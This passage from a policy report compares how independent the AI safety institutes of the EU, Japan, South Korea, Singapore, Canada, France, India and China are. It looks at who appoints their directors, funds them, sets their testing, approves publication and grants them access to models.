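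The case for an agency starts from the Office's combination of testing and industry promotion. An agency could have a director with a fixed term and publish findings in its own name, while DG CONNECT continued to promote the industry. If the Commission chose for diplomatic reasons not to act against an American developer, the public could still read the agency's findings. The EU already divides the work this way for medicines, where the European Medicines Agency assesses a drug and publishes its opinion, and the Commission makes the legal decision.

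One legal reply is that EU courts have, since the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, limited how much discretion the institutions can hand to other bodies, and a decision to recall a frontier model would involve a lot of discretion. But EU agencies can still hold some enforcement powers. The European Securities and Markets Authority, for example, supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them.

A better objection is the time it would take to set up a new agency. The EU passed the law creating its Anti-Money Laundering Authority in 2024, and the authority is not due to supervise financial firms directly until 2028. An AI agency on the same schedule would miss several generations of models, and it would compete with the Office for the same few specialists. It might not be more independent of governments either, because national representatives usually hold most of the seats on an EU agency's management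 board. A small agency would also have less influence than the Commission in a dispute with Washington.

These objections apply mainly to moving the power to fine companies and recall models. They are weaker against a separate body that only tests models and publishes the results, since the Commission would still make the legal decisions. Protecting evaluators' independence within the present structure would be quicker still. The AI Act could give the Office's evaluators the kind of independence that British air accident investigators have within their ministry, and require a public summary of each evaluation.

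The act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the Office has enough powers and resources. That would be a natural time to reconsider the Office's independence, although the Commission would be assessing part of itself.

### The six questions applied to the AI Office

1. Who appoints and dismisses the director? The Commission does. The founding decision does not mention a director, so it sets no term and no protection from removal. EU staff rules make it hard to dismiss a senior official outright, but the Commission can move one to another post.

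2. Who sets the budget, and for how long? Parliament and the member states approve the EU budget each year. The Office's operating money comes from the AI section of the Digital Europe Programme, which ends in 2027 with the EU's current long-term budget. DG CONNECT supplies officials from its own staff.

3. Who decides what the Office tests? The Commission does, after consulting the AI Board. It needs one of the two grounds in Article 92, either doubts about compliance that documents have not settled or a possible systemic risk. The scientific panel can propose a subject but cannot insist on it.

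4. Who approves publication? The Commission does. Articles 88 to 94 contain no duty to publish an evaluation of a model, and Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, investigations and security interests. If the Office tested a frontier model and found it dangerous, the Commission could act on the result without releasing it.

5. Who can abolish or move the Office? The Commission could revise its 2024 decision and give the work to another department, since Article 88 preserves its right to organize itself. Only Parliament and the member states together could remove the enforcement powers or transfer them to an agency. The law therefore protects the job of supervising models better than it protects the team that does it.

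6. What entitles it to see a model? For a model on the EU market, Article 92 does, and a provider that refuses access faces a fine. For a model still in development, the Office has to rely largely on the developer's cooperation.

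## Japan, South Korea and Singapore: institutes hosted by existing organizations

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each placed an AI safety institute inside an existing organization. Each host is a legal person separate from the state, and its own employees are not civil servants. This formally puts the institutes farther from ministers than the British, American and European ones, but governments still pay for the work and set much of its direction.

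| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding document | Joint press release, February 2024 | Government decision, October 2024 | Designation by a public authority, May 2024 |
| Host body | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Nanyang Technological University |
| Supervising ministry | Economy ministry for the host, Cabinet Office for policy | Science ministry | Digital ministry, through the same authority |
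| Main source of money | Public funding through the host | Science ministry | S$50 million research grant |
| Staff employer | Host, alongside people on loan from other bodies | Host | Host |

### Japan: an IT agency and a council of ministries

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Japanese institute on 21 December 2023, and it opened inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) on 14 February 2024. No statute created it. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the Cabinet Office and IPA jointly announced its founding, and METI published the announcement as *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). In June 2024 the cabinet confirmed the institute's role in its innovation strategy, according to 春夏冬's article on the Japanese and Korean institutes, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (2026).

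IPA sets Japan's national examinations for IT engineers and helps businesses with cybersecurity. About 10,900 small and medium-sized companies had adopted one of its security services by March 2026, according to IPA's *サイバーセキュリティお助け隊サービス（新類型）実証事業*. IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a legal form Japan introduced in 2001 to move public services out of ministries without privatizing them. Such an agency has legal personality and an act that defines its purpose. The responsible minister, who for IPA is the economy minister, appoints its president, sets its multi-year goals and assesses the results. The nearest British equivalent is a non-departmental public body. The Japanese name for the form includes the word "independent", which refers to daily management, not policy.

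The institute also answers to a council of ministries in the Cabinet Office. According to a June 2024 presentation (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2024), the council deliberates on important matters and a steering committee inside the institute reports to it, then once a month. Ten ministries and agencies were taking part in December 2024, according to a later presentation (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2024), and twelve by August 2025 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). They include the defence ministry, the police and the agriculture ministry.

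Under the 2025 arrangement, the council reviews government policy, and the steering committee, which the institute's director chairs, assesses projects. With twelve ministries involved, none can easily use the institute for its own purposes. But each can presumably object to work that affects its field, and reaching agreement takes time.

Four research organizations take part alongside IPA, including RIKEN, Japan's largest general science institute, and the National Institute of Informatics. Several people hold two posts. The director, Akiko Murakami, works part-time and was an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan when she took the job. Her deputy Kenji Hiramoto was also running an IPA center in 2024.

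The institute's work has grown since 2024, when it planned to rely on other countries' tests. It is now building Japanese benchmarks in eight areas, including bias, leaks of personal data and the behaviour of AI agents. It also works with companies on evaluations for particular uses, such as health care and robotics. In 2026 it scored models' ability to develop attack code on a 16-point scale. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, as 春夏冬 notes.

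### What Japan's AI law changes

Japan's AI law came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It does not name the institute, and its main purpose is to promote the use of AI. Article 16 lets the government gather information, analyse cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance. Under Article 7, businesses are asked to cooperate. Neither article carries a penalty, as 日本時事新聞 explains in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report on plans to revise the law.

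A government working group on those plans first met on 28 October 2026. One member questioned whether officials could use Article 16 to demand a report when harm was only likely, since the article applies only after an infringement has happened. On 11 November the group's secretariat proposed four additions to the law: a duty on providers of powerful AI to take safety measures, a duty to report to the government, a power for the government to make recommendations, and a power for it to issue orders backed by penalties.

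A week later the group added a larger role for the institute. It also disclosed in its outline that some companies, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with an inquiry under Article 16 (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る*, 2026). On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that ministers want to submit to parliament soon (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026).

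The outline did not specify how far the institute's role would expand. Parliament could give it a list of tasks but keep IPA as its host and the council above it, with the government holding the new powers. The institute would then have a firmer legal basis but no more freedom to publish. South Korea has already tried something similar.

### South Korea: an institute with its own article in the law

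In May 2024 South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced that the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) would host an AI safety institute (Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024). The government confirmed the decision in October (The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*). The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul.

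ETRI is a state-funded laboratory with its own legal personality. A research council appoints its president, and the science ministry oversees the council. The ministry can therefore influence the institute through its host's leadership as well as through funding.

The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters at the opening that it was "not a regulatory agency" (The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). He also promised to help Korean AI companies reduce risks that could make them less competitive abroad (The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*). A company that sees the institute as a helper may be more willing to share a model with it, but may also expect it to be discreet about what it finds.

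By October 2026 South Korea's institute was building a national system for evaluating AI safety, according to the ETNews report *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026). That month its researchers met their Japanese counterparts for a first joint technical workshop. The Korean researchers presented their red-teaming of models that handle images and sound as well as text. The two institutes announced no further joint projects.

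South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the act came into force in January 2026. Article 12 is devoted to the institute, according to the table of contents published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). Article 11 covers the AI Policy Center. The act called on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" both bodies, according to *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, an analysis by the Stimson Center, a think tank.

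As parliament passed it, however, Article 12 permits the minister to operate the institute but does not clearly require it. It lists tasks such as analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and working with other countries, and lets the government pay for them. It gives the director no fixed term, does not protect the institute from instructions and grants no right to publish. A minister could not remove the tasks from the law without parliament, but could give them to a different host or fund very little of the work.

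The AI Policy Center shows how much choice the minister has. The center has its own article in the act, but it is not a separate organization. The ministry opened it in June 2026 inside another existing body, the National Information Society Agency, according to 강 (2026), *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*.

Being named in statute therefore gives the South Korean institute recognition, and perhaps helps it last, but does not make it independent of the science ministry. Parliament could change that by amending the same article. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a paper from an American think tank that receives money from technology companies, proposes authorizing the institute to test AI systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF wants this mainly because it thinks the computing power used to train a model is a poor indicator of its risk. But a legal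 right to publish would also make it harder for the ministry to suppress an unwelcome result.

Members of parliament have had other priorities. They introduced nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Others cover issues such as the labelling of AI-generated images and the use of AI to manage employees.

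### Singapore: a university center with a second title

Singapore's AI Safety Institute began as a research center with a wider purpose. In June 2022 the communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had appointed Nanyang Technological University (NTU) to set up a Digital Trust Centre (appliedHE's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*). The center would study "trust technologies", such as ways to analyze data without exposing personal details, and help local businesses in the field grow. IMDA designated it as Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024 (NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

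NTU is a public university but not part of the government. Since 2006 it has been a non-profit company under its own act of parliament. The education minister appoints its trustees, but the university employs its academics. The Singaporean institute is therefore the farthest of the three from a ministry, at least formally.

Designation is an administrative decision and changed little in law. The center did not become a legal person or gain any power over companies, but it did gain an official role. Singapore had an institute that could join the international network, and the center had a reason to put more effort into AI safety. After the designation, the center listed its research areas as testing and evaluation, safe model design, checks on AI-generated content, and governance. It also took on a role in making policy, which university laboratories do not normally have, and the Singapore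 AI Safety Institute lists developing policies as part of its work.

The digital ministry shapes this work mainly through IMDA, which answers to the ministry. IMDA gave the center its title and, together with the National Research Foundation, a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. The center describes itself in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* as advancing AI safety "in partnership with" IMDA. IMDA, its partner in testing, regulates telecommunications and media but also promotes the digital economy, so it has an interest in seeing businesses adopt AI.

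The center has also kept its industry ties. Its featured partners include the payments company Mastercard, which opened a joint laboratory with NTU in 2022 (Digital Trust Centre). Mastercard does not build frontier models, so the conflict of interest is small. A similar laboratory with a leading AI developer would be a bigger problem, and the designation does not appear to prevent one.

### The six questions applied to the three institutes

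1. Who appoints and dismisses the director? The Japanese government and IPA announced Murakami's appointment together. In South Korea and Singapore the formal decision presumably lies with the host, as the employer. No statute protects any of the three directors from removal. A professor who lost the post in Singapore might at least keep a job at the university.

2. Who sets the budget, and for how long? The Japanese institute depends on IPA's public funding, and CFG could not establish the institute's own share in 2024. South Korea's science ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, against more than 6 trillion on AI performance and infrastructure. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, takes the figures from data that an opposition-style critic would welcome but that a member of the governing party, Lee Ju-hee, obtained. Singapore's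 grant covers several years, but it came under a national research plan for the period to 2025 (IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*).

3. Who decides what the institute tests? In Japan the steering committee assesses projects within the policy that the council reviews. The South Korean institute works from the tasks in Article 12, under the science ministry. In Singapore the center and IMDA set priorities together, and the terms of a grant can settle a good deal before any experiment begins.

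4. Who approves publication? No law guarantees any of the three institutes a right to publish. The Japanese one has published scores for named models, which is a good sign. Its host can be less open. IPA released the minutes of a group that is revising two ministries' guidelines on AI risks, but the working papers from all three meetings stayed secret, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). Academics in Singapore normally publish their own research, though a test for IMDA or a company could come with other terms.

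5. Who can abolish or move the institute? The Japanese cabinet could move the institute without a new law, although it would need one to abolish IPA. South Korea's science minister could probably choose a new host, while only parliament could delete Article 12. IMDA could designate another center in Singapore, and NTU would still have its Digital Trust Centre.

6. What entitles it to see a model? In all three countries, mainly the developer's consent. The Japanese institute signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and with OpenAI in May 2026. The South Korean act requires developers of the largest models to report on safety, but to the minister and not to the institute.

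### What a host provides and what it costs

The best-documented advantage of using a host is that an institute can open quickly. Japan needed less than two months, and Singapore only had to give an existing center a new title. South Korea took about six months from the minister's announcement. But these dates don't show how soon an institute could do useful tests. Singapore's center tested a frontier model early, but it had already been working for two years. CFG suggests that existing organizations may benefit from their established processes and expertise. It calls this only a "potential implication", which is fair because most of the institutes it compared were less than a year old.

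Hosts and their partners also supply researchers. For example, Satoshi Sekine, who presented the Japanese benchmark project in May 2026, belongs to both the institute and the National Institute of Informatics. Sharing researchers partly answers the criticism, recorded by Araujo and colleagues, that safety institutes may duplicate the work of existing bodies. It is less clear that a host can attract people from the leading AI companies, as the UK institute did in its first months.

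All three hosts can set salaries outside the civil service scales, and in January 2024 the South Korean government exempted ETRI and similar laboratories from some of its common rules on hiring and pay. The institutes could therefore pay more than the civil service, but there is little evidence so far that they do. A public laboratory or university still has a limited budget, and it may be reluctant to pay a newcomer far more than its own senior scientists.

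The drawbacks are harder to document. Each institute answers to both its host and the part of government that directs its work, but there is no public evidence that this has distorted any findings. The risk would be greatest if, for example, the Japanese institute found a serious flaw in a model that the economy ministry had subsidized. The ministry oversees IPA, so IPA would have a reason to avoid embarrassing it. A host with a strong scientific reputation, such as NIST in the United States, might resist the pressure, but it could also decide that defending one small unit was not worth the trouble.

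The institutes' weak public identity shows in small details. A Japanese headline about the attack-code scores credited "IPA's AI safety body", and IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* directs questions for the Singaporean institute to the Digital Trust Centre's address at NTU. It is arguable but not established that this reduces the institutes' influence. The host's name may even help a technical body, because many companies already know IPA, ETRI or NTU.

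The claim that hosted institutes have less standing with foreign companies is weaker still. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed agreements with the Japanese institute, although a memorandum does not show how much access they gave it. Some developers told CFG they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. This anecdotal evidence suggests that companies care more about a tester's skill than its legal form. The companies that refused to help with Japan's Article 16 inquiry were turning down the Japanese government itself, so a more prestigious host for the institute would probably not have changed their minds.

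## Canada, France and India: institutes built from several organizations

Canada, France and India announced AI safety institutes between November 2024 and January 2025, and all three divided the work among several organizations. These organizations keep their own staff, budgets and legal duties, but share a name, some government funding and a ministry or secretariat that coordinates them. They do much of the institute's work themselves, whereas the members of the US center's consortium only advise a center that NIST runs.

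Like a hosted institute, such an arrangement can open quickly. The difficulties start when someone outside wants to make an agreement with the institute.

### Signing an agreement without a legal entity

The UK institute has no legal personality either, but a company contracting with it knows that the government will sign. When an institute has several members, the company has to find out which of them it is dealing with and whether the contract binds the others.

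Suppose an institute consists of a ministry, a public laboratory and a university, and a developer offers it two weeks with an unreleased model on condition that the testers keep the model's details secret. The laboratory's engineers will run the tests, so the laboratory signs the agreement and receives the access keys, and its staff promise confidentiality. If the engineers then get a result that only a biologist at the university could interpret, they cannot send it to her until the developer approves her involvement or signs a second agreement, because the university has not promised confidentiality. The laboratory may even need permission to show the result to the ministry. If the university later leaks a secret, the developer will probably blame the laboratory, which has no authority over the university's staff.

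The members can solve most of this in advance with a contract that sets out which of them will sign for all, what secrecy rules everyone will follow, and who will pay if something goes wrong. But such a contract takes time to negotiate, and it does not settle the institute's opinion of a model. If the laboratory considers the model safe and the university disagrees, somebody needs the authority to speak for both, or the institute has to publish two opinions.

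### Canada: a ministry, a national laboratory and a charity

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is abbreviated CAISI, as the US center was until autumn 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives the institute's initial budget as C$50 million over five years. The institute is based in an office of the innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). That office coordinates policy and deals with other countries, while two other organizations run the research, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister.

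| Organization | Legal position | Job in the institute | Initial funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation ministry | Government department | Leads the institute and coordinates policy | Part of the remaining C$23 million |
| National Research Council (NRC) | Public corporation with its own act | Runs projects that the government chooses | Part of the remaining C$23 million |
| CIFAR | Registered charity | Awards grants to researchers | C$27 million |

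The figure for CIFAR comes from *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), which gives no separate amounts for the ministry and the NRC. In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million in ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, partly for "transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy does not specify the period this money covers or how it will be divided among the three organizations.

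Governments use the institute's name loosely in its agreements with other countries. In March 2026 Canada concluded the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The parties are the two countries' departments, not their institutes. An ISED official signed on behalf of Alexandra Dostal, who was both a senior assistant deputy minister at ISED and the institute's executive director. In July the Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a memorandum themselves, according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026).

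The difference matters little as long as the agreement is not binding. The Australian memorandum creates no legal obligations and keeps disputes out of court. It provides for each side to treat the other's material as confidential, but leaves intellectual property to separate instruments such as licences and non-disclosure agreements. Those are often binding contracts, so a body with legal personality has to sign them. For Canada, the signatory could be the Crown, acting through the ministry, or the NRC or CIFAR in its own name.

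The government also signed for the institute in its best-known agreement with a company. In June 2025 it concluded a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, which covers research with the institute. It also covers the use of Cohere's products in government services and Cohere's plans for data centres, as BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reports. Cohere had already received C$240 million from the government for computing, and its chief executive had registered to lobby federal officials on several subjects, including providing expertise to the institute's team. The memorandum combines the government's roles as investor, customer and tester, which would give a ministry several reasons to play down a serious fault in one of Cohere's models. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

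### What OpenAI gave the Canadian institute

The clearest case of the institute receiving confidential company information followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations but had not told the police. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March and demanded changes.

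On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). Exactly what OpenAI handed over is unclear. Karadeglija writes that the government wanted the institute to examine the company's model. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon instead plans to have the institute examine an OpenAI report on new systems for identifying dangerous users. "Protocols" fits the second account better, which would mean the institute is reviewing the company's procedures, which is useful but does not test the model.

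In both accounts, the institute was to advise Solomon's office, which had asked for the work. The institute does not appear to have published its report by early December. The public may never see the full report, because Canada's access to information law generally requires officials to withhold confidential technical information that a company has supplied. The ministry could still release the conclusions. Since the ministry leads the institute, it would presumably also decide what the institute said if the NRC's scientists disagreed with ministry officials.

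### Whether research grants are more independent

A professor with a CIFAR grant does not work for the government. She researches a question she proposed and can normally publish without a minister's permission. Public employees carry out the NRC's projects, which start from the government's priorities. The grants therefore allow more independence in publishing.

Their funding still gives the ministry some influence. CIFAR receives its C$27 million under a contribution agreement, so under Canadian government practice it must meet conditions and account for the spending. The ministry is also one of CIFAR's main supporters outside AI safety. ISED's *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR* lists C$48 million for its core work and C$160 million for the national AI strategy from 2021 to 2031. Because CIFAR depends on the ministry for so much money,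 it has a reason to avoid quarrels with it, even if officials never interfere with a grant.

The government can also use CIFAR to carry out its own commitments. In 2025 it pledged C$1 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK institute leads, and paid the money through CIFAR (BetaKit, *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*). CIFAR (2026) announced alignment projects worth C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. The scientists could presumably reach their own conclusions, but an agreement between two governments determined the subject.

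A different conflict of interest could arise among the researchers. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists the members of the council that advises CIFAR on the program. Counting the program's two co-directors, eight of the eleven people had posts or affiliations at Mila, Amii or the Vector Institute, Canada's three national AI institutes, whose researchers are also obvious candidates for the grants. Some overlap is hard to avoid because Canada has a limited number of AI safety experts, and members can withdraw from decisions about their colleagues. Still, the arrangement does more to protect research from ministers' influence than to protect outside researchers from favoritism within an established group.

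The larger limitation is that grant-funded research and government tests mostly address different questions. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the co-directors planned to begin with current and emerging risks, not the possible long-term danger from AI much more intelligent than people. One of the program's two larger projects deals with fake evidence in the justice system, and the other with AI models' bias against dialects. This research is worthwhile, but a minister could not learn from it whether a new frontier model can help someone attack a power grid.

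Grants also don't give researchers access to unreleased models. Academics can publish freely partly because they usually study models that are already available. If CIFAR arranged early access for them, the developer would probably ask for the same secrecy it asks of government testers, and the academics would lose much of that freedom.

### France: four members and two steering bodies

France's institute is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, or INESIA in its French initials. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, announced it on 31 January 2025, according to InDiplomacy. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government strategy document from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, presents INESIA as a first in Europe, although the UK institute was more than a year older.

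INESIA builds on the kind of cooperation that Inria and LNE began in 2024 with their AI Evaluation Center. Both are members, along with ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a government unit of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms (LNE, 2025). Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) explains that INESIA is meant to bring together existing specialists. It appears to have no legal entity of its own.

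Two government bodies lead it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), the economy ministry's department for business and industry. Among the members, ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN, and PEReN depends on the DGE for its administration.

ANSSI and PEReN have no legal personality, so the French state is the party to their contracts. Inria and LNE are public establishments that can sign their own. A developer could hire LNE to measure a model's reliability, but would have to contract with the state for ANSSI to examine the model's ability to attack computer networks. Each member would hold the information it received under its own agreement, and sharing it could be difficult. LNE might have company secrets that ANSSI had no right to see, and ANSSI might have classified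 knowledge of cyberattacks that it could not give to LNE's engineers.

LNE is well suited to confidential work because its business is testing products for companies. It has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in fields such as language processing and robotics. Its testing business also gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose products it tests.

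The two steering bodies could easily disagree. Suppose ANSSI found that a model from Mistral AI was unusually helpful to hackers. The SGDSN might want to warn the public, while the DGE worried about damaging a French company on uncertain evidence. Both would presumably have to agree before INESIA issued a warning in its own name, and if they could not, the prime minister's office would have to decide. But some of INESIA's members could still speak during such a dispute, because ANSSI already publishes security warnings under its own name and Inria's researchers publish in scientific journals.

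France could have given the partners a common legal entity without setting up a conventional agency. French law allows public bodies to form a "public interest group" (*groupement d'intérêt public*), which has legal personality, a director and voting rules that the members set out in a founding agreement. Such a group could sign one contract with a developer and apply the same secrecy rules to everyone working on a test. But it would take longer to negotiate, and it would not be independent if the SGDSN and the DGE held most of the votes.

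### India: a hub and its cells

India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government program that began in March 2024 to develop the country's AI industry and spread the benefits of AI. In a February release, IndiaAI (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design in which the mission runs the hub, and universities, research institutions and companies join it for particular projects. The research is supposed to use Indian data and reflect the country's many languages and cultures.

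The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology invited organizations to apply by 9 June 2025 to become partners. According to a summary by fundsforNGOs, a website that lists funding opportunities, the call was open to academic institutions, startups, "industry leaders" and government agencies, among others. Each successful applicant must set up an in-house "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" and carry out the work allocated to it.

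IndiaAI runs separate competitions for individual research projects. It chooses a subject and issues a call, such as the *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, and teams submit proposals. The ministry and its mission therefore control the subjects, the choice of partners and most of the money. The partners control their own staff and, presumably, the details of their methods.

It is less obvious who would sign a contract with an AI company. The document on stress testing describes IndiaAI as an "Independent Business Division" under the ministry. Another IndiaAI call puts the division under the Digital India Corporation, a non-profit company that the ministry set up. The word "independent" does not give IndiaAI legal personality in either case. The corporation can sign contracts in its own name, whereas the constitution requires the ministry to make them in the name of the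 president of India. A partner could sign for its own cell, but that would not bind the other cells.

The openness to industry could make developers cautious, because they would not want their confidential information to go to a cell hosted by a competing Indian AI company. The hub could promise to send a model only to a university, but it would have to enforce this separation among organizations it does not own. It would also need to stop a company's cell from evaluating the company's own products. The summary of the call mentions no rule on either point, although the partnership agreements may contain one.

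If two cells disagreed about a model, the hub would be best placed to speak for the institute, since it allocates the work. A university could still publish a dissenting paper if its agreement allowed that, but it might hesitate if it hoped for more work from the ministry.

### Answers to the six questions

| Question | Canada | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the director? | The government; a senior ISED official held the post in March 2026 | Presumably the government, through the steering bodies | Presumably the ministry or IndiaAI |
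| Who sets the budget? | The government, initially for five years | The members' own budgets, with help from the France 2030 investment plan | The government, through the IndiaAI Mission |
| Who decides what to test? | The government for NRC projects; researchers and CIFAR for grants | The steering bodies and the members | IndiaAI, which allocates work to partners |
| Who approves publication? | The ministry for institute reports; normally the researchers for grant-funded work | Presumably the steering bodies for joint findings | Presumably IndiaAI, depending on each partner's agreement |
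| Who can abolish or move it? | The government | The government | The government |
| What entitles it to see a model? | The developer's consent | The developer's consent | The developer's consent |

Only the AI Office can use the AI Act's power to demand access to a general-purpose model, so France's EU membership does not give INESIA stronger access rights. Lowey notes that the Canadian institute has no regulatory authority.

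Each government could end its arrangement by closing the coordinating office and withdrawing the money. The larger member organizations would survive and keep much of their expertise. If Canada closed its institute, for example, the NRC could keep studying deepfakes and CIFAR could look for another sponsor. Canada would mainly lose the common program and the official who represents it abroad.

### Work done by late 2026

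Canada has the best-documented results of the three. By about the end of 2025, the institute had started 13 government-directed projects with the NRC, on topics including deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous AI agents. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. The alignment grants brought the number of projects to 16. In March 2026, CIFAR announced eight more projects on AI's social effects, worth over C$1 million combined (Davidson, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, 2026).

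The institute has done much of its testing with other countries. It helped publish joint test results at the Paris summit in February 2025 and contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to evaluations led by Singapore and the UK. It and Australia lead the international network's research on AI-generated content. According to ISED's official page for the institute, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, it published its first blog post in July 2026, which advises evaluators on what to disclose about their tests. It does not appear to have published an evaluation of a leading frontier model on its own.

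The budget may explain this just as well as the legal form does. Canada's C$50 million over five years is about US$7 million a year, less than the regular budget of the US center, and more than half of it goes to grants. The October 2026 agreement with the UK could help if it leads to coordinated evaluations. The two governments also intend to use Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports, according to ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

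INESIA's members also publish under their own names, which makes it harder to credit the institute with particular results. LNE gained most of its experience before INESIA existed and would probably have continued testing AI without it. In India, the mission had selected eight projects on responsible AI by February 2025 and was inviting proposals for more tools, including ones to detect deepfakes. This kind of research suits a network of universities because each team can work separately and needs no confidential information from a frontier developer.

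Developers can also give an organization outside the institute access to a frontier model. In June 2026 Anthropic gave the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the government's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model (Reevely and Osman, *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*, 2026). The choice made sense because Mythos has strong hacking abilities and the agency defends the country's networks. But the agency is not one of the three organizations that make up the Canadian institute, so the institute would need the agency's cooperation, and possibly Anthropic's permission, to learn from the agency's experience with Mythos.

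## China: an association of research institutions

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which eight universities, laboratories and state research bodies launched in February 2025. It resembles the Canadian, French and Indian institutes, except that no ministry or government office publicly leads it. Its organizers say it represents China in dealings with other countries' institutes. They have not said which authority supervises it or whether it has registered as an association.

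### Eight founders and a launch in Paris

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the association's hub. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the association's address and phone number are at Tsinghua. The other founders are Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research bodies of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

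One of the MIIT bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), already tested AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), is a more surprising choice because it has done little on AI. But it coordinates more than 20 organizations, including the national semiconductor association, so Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or speak for industrial development.

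The same study traces the association to the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, which China attended. Some Chinese scholars with good government connections wanted an institute like those that Britain and the US announced there. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership added a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", though it did not say which risks it meant. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to be competing to become the national institute. One contender was the Chinese AI Safety Network, announced that June by Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation, which Araujo and colleagues noted that people sometimes described as China's equivalent. But in November 2024, when the international network first met, China still had no official institute, according to Elmgren and Guest, in *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?*

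The founders presented CnAISDA on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. A network allowed the government to support several rival institutions without choosing one over the others, though not all of them became members. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the member list omitted the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which Zeng directs, and a similarly named group in Shanghai. However, Zeng appears on the association's website.

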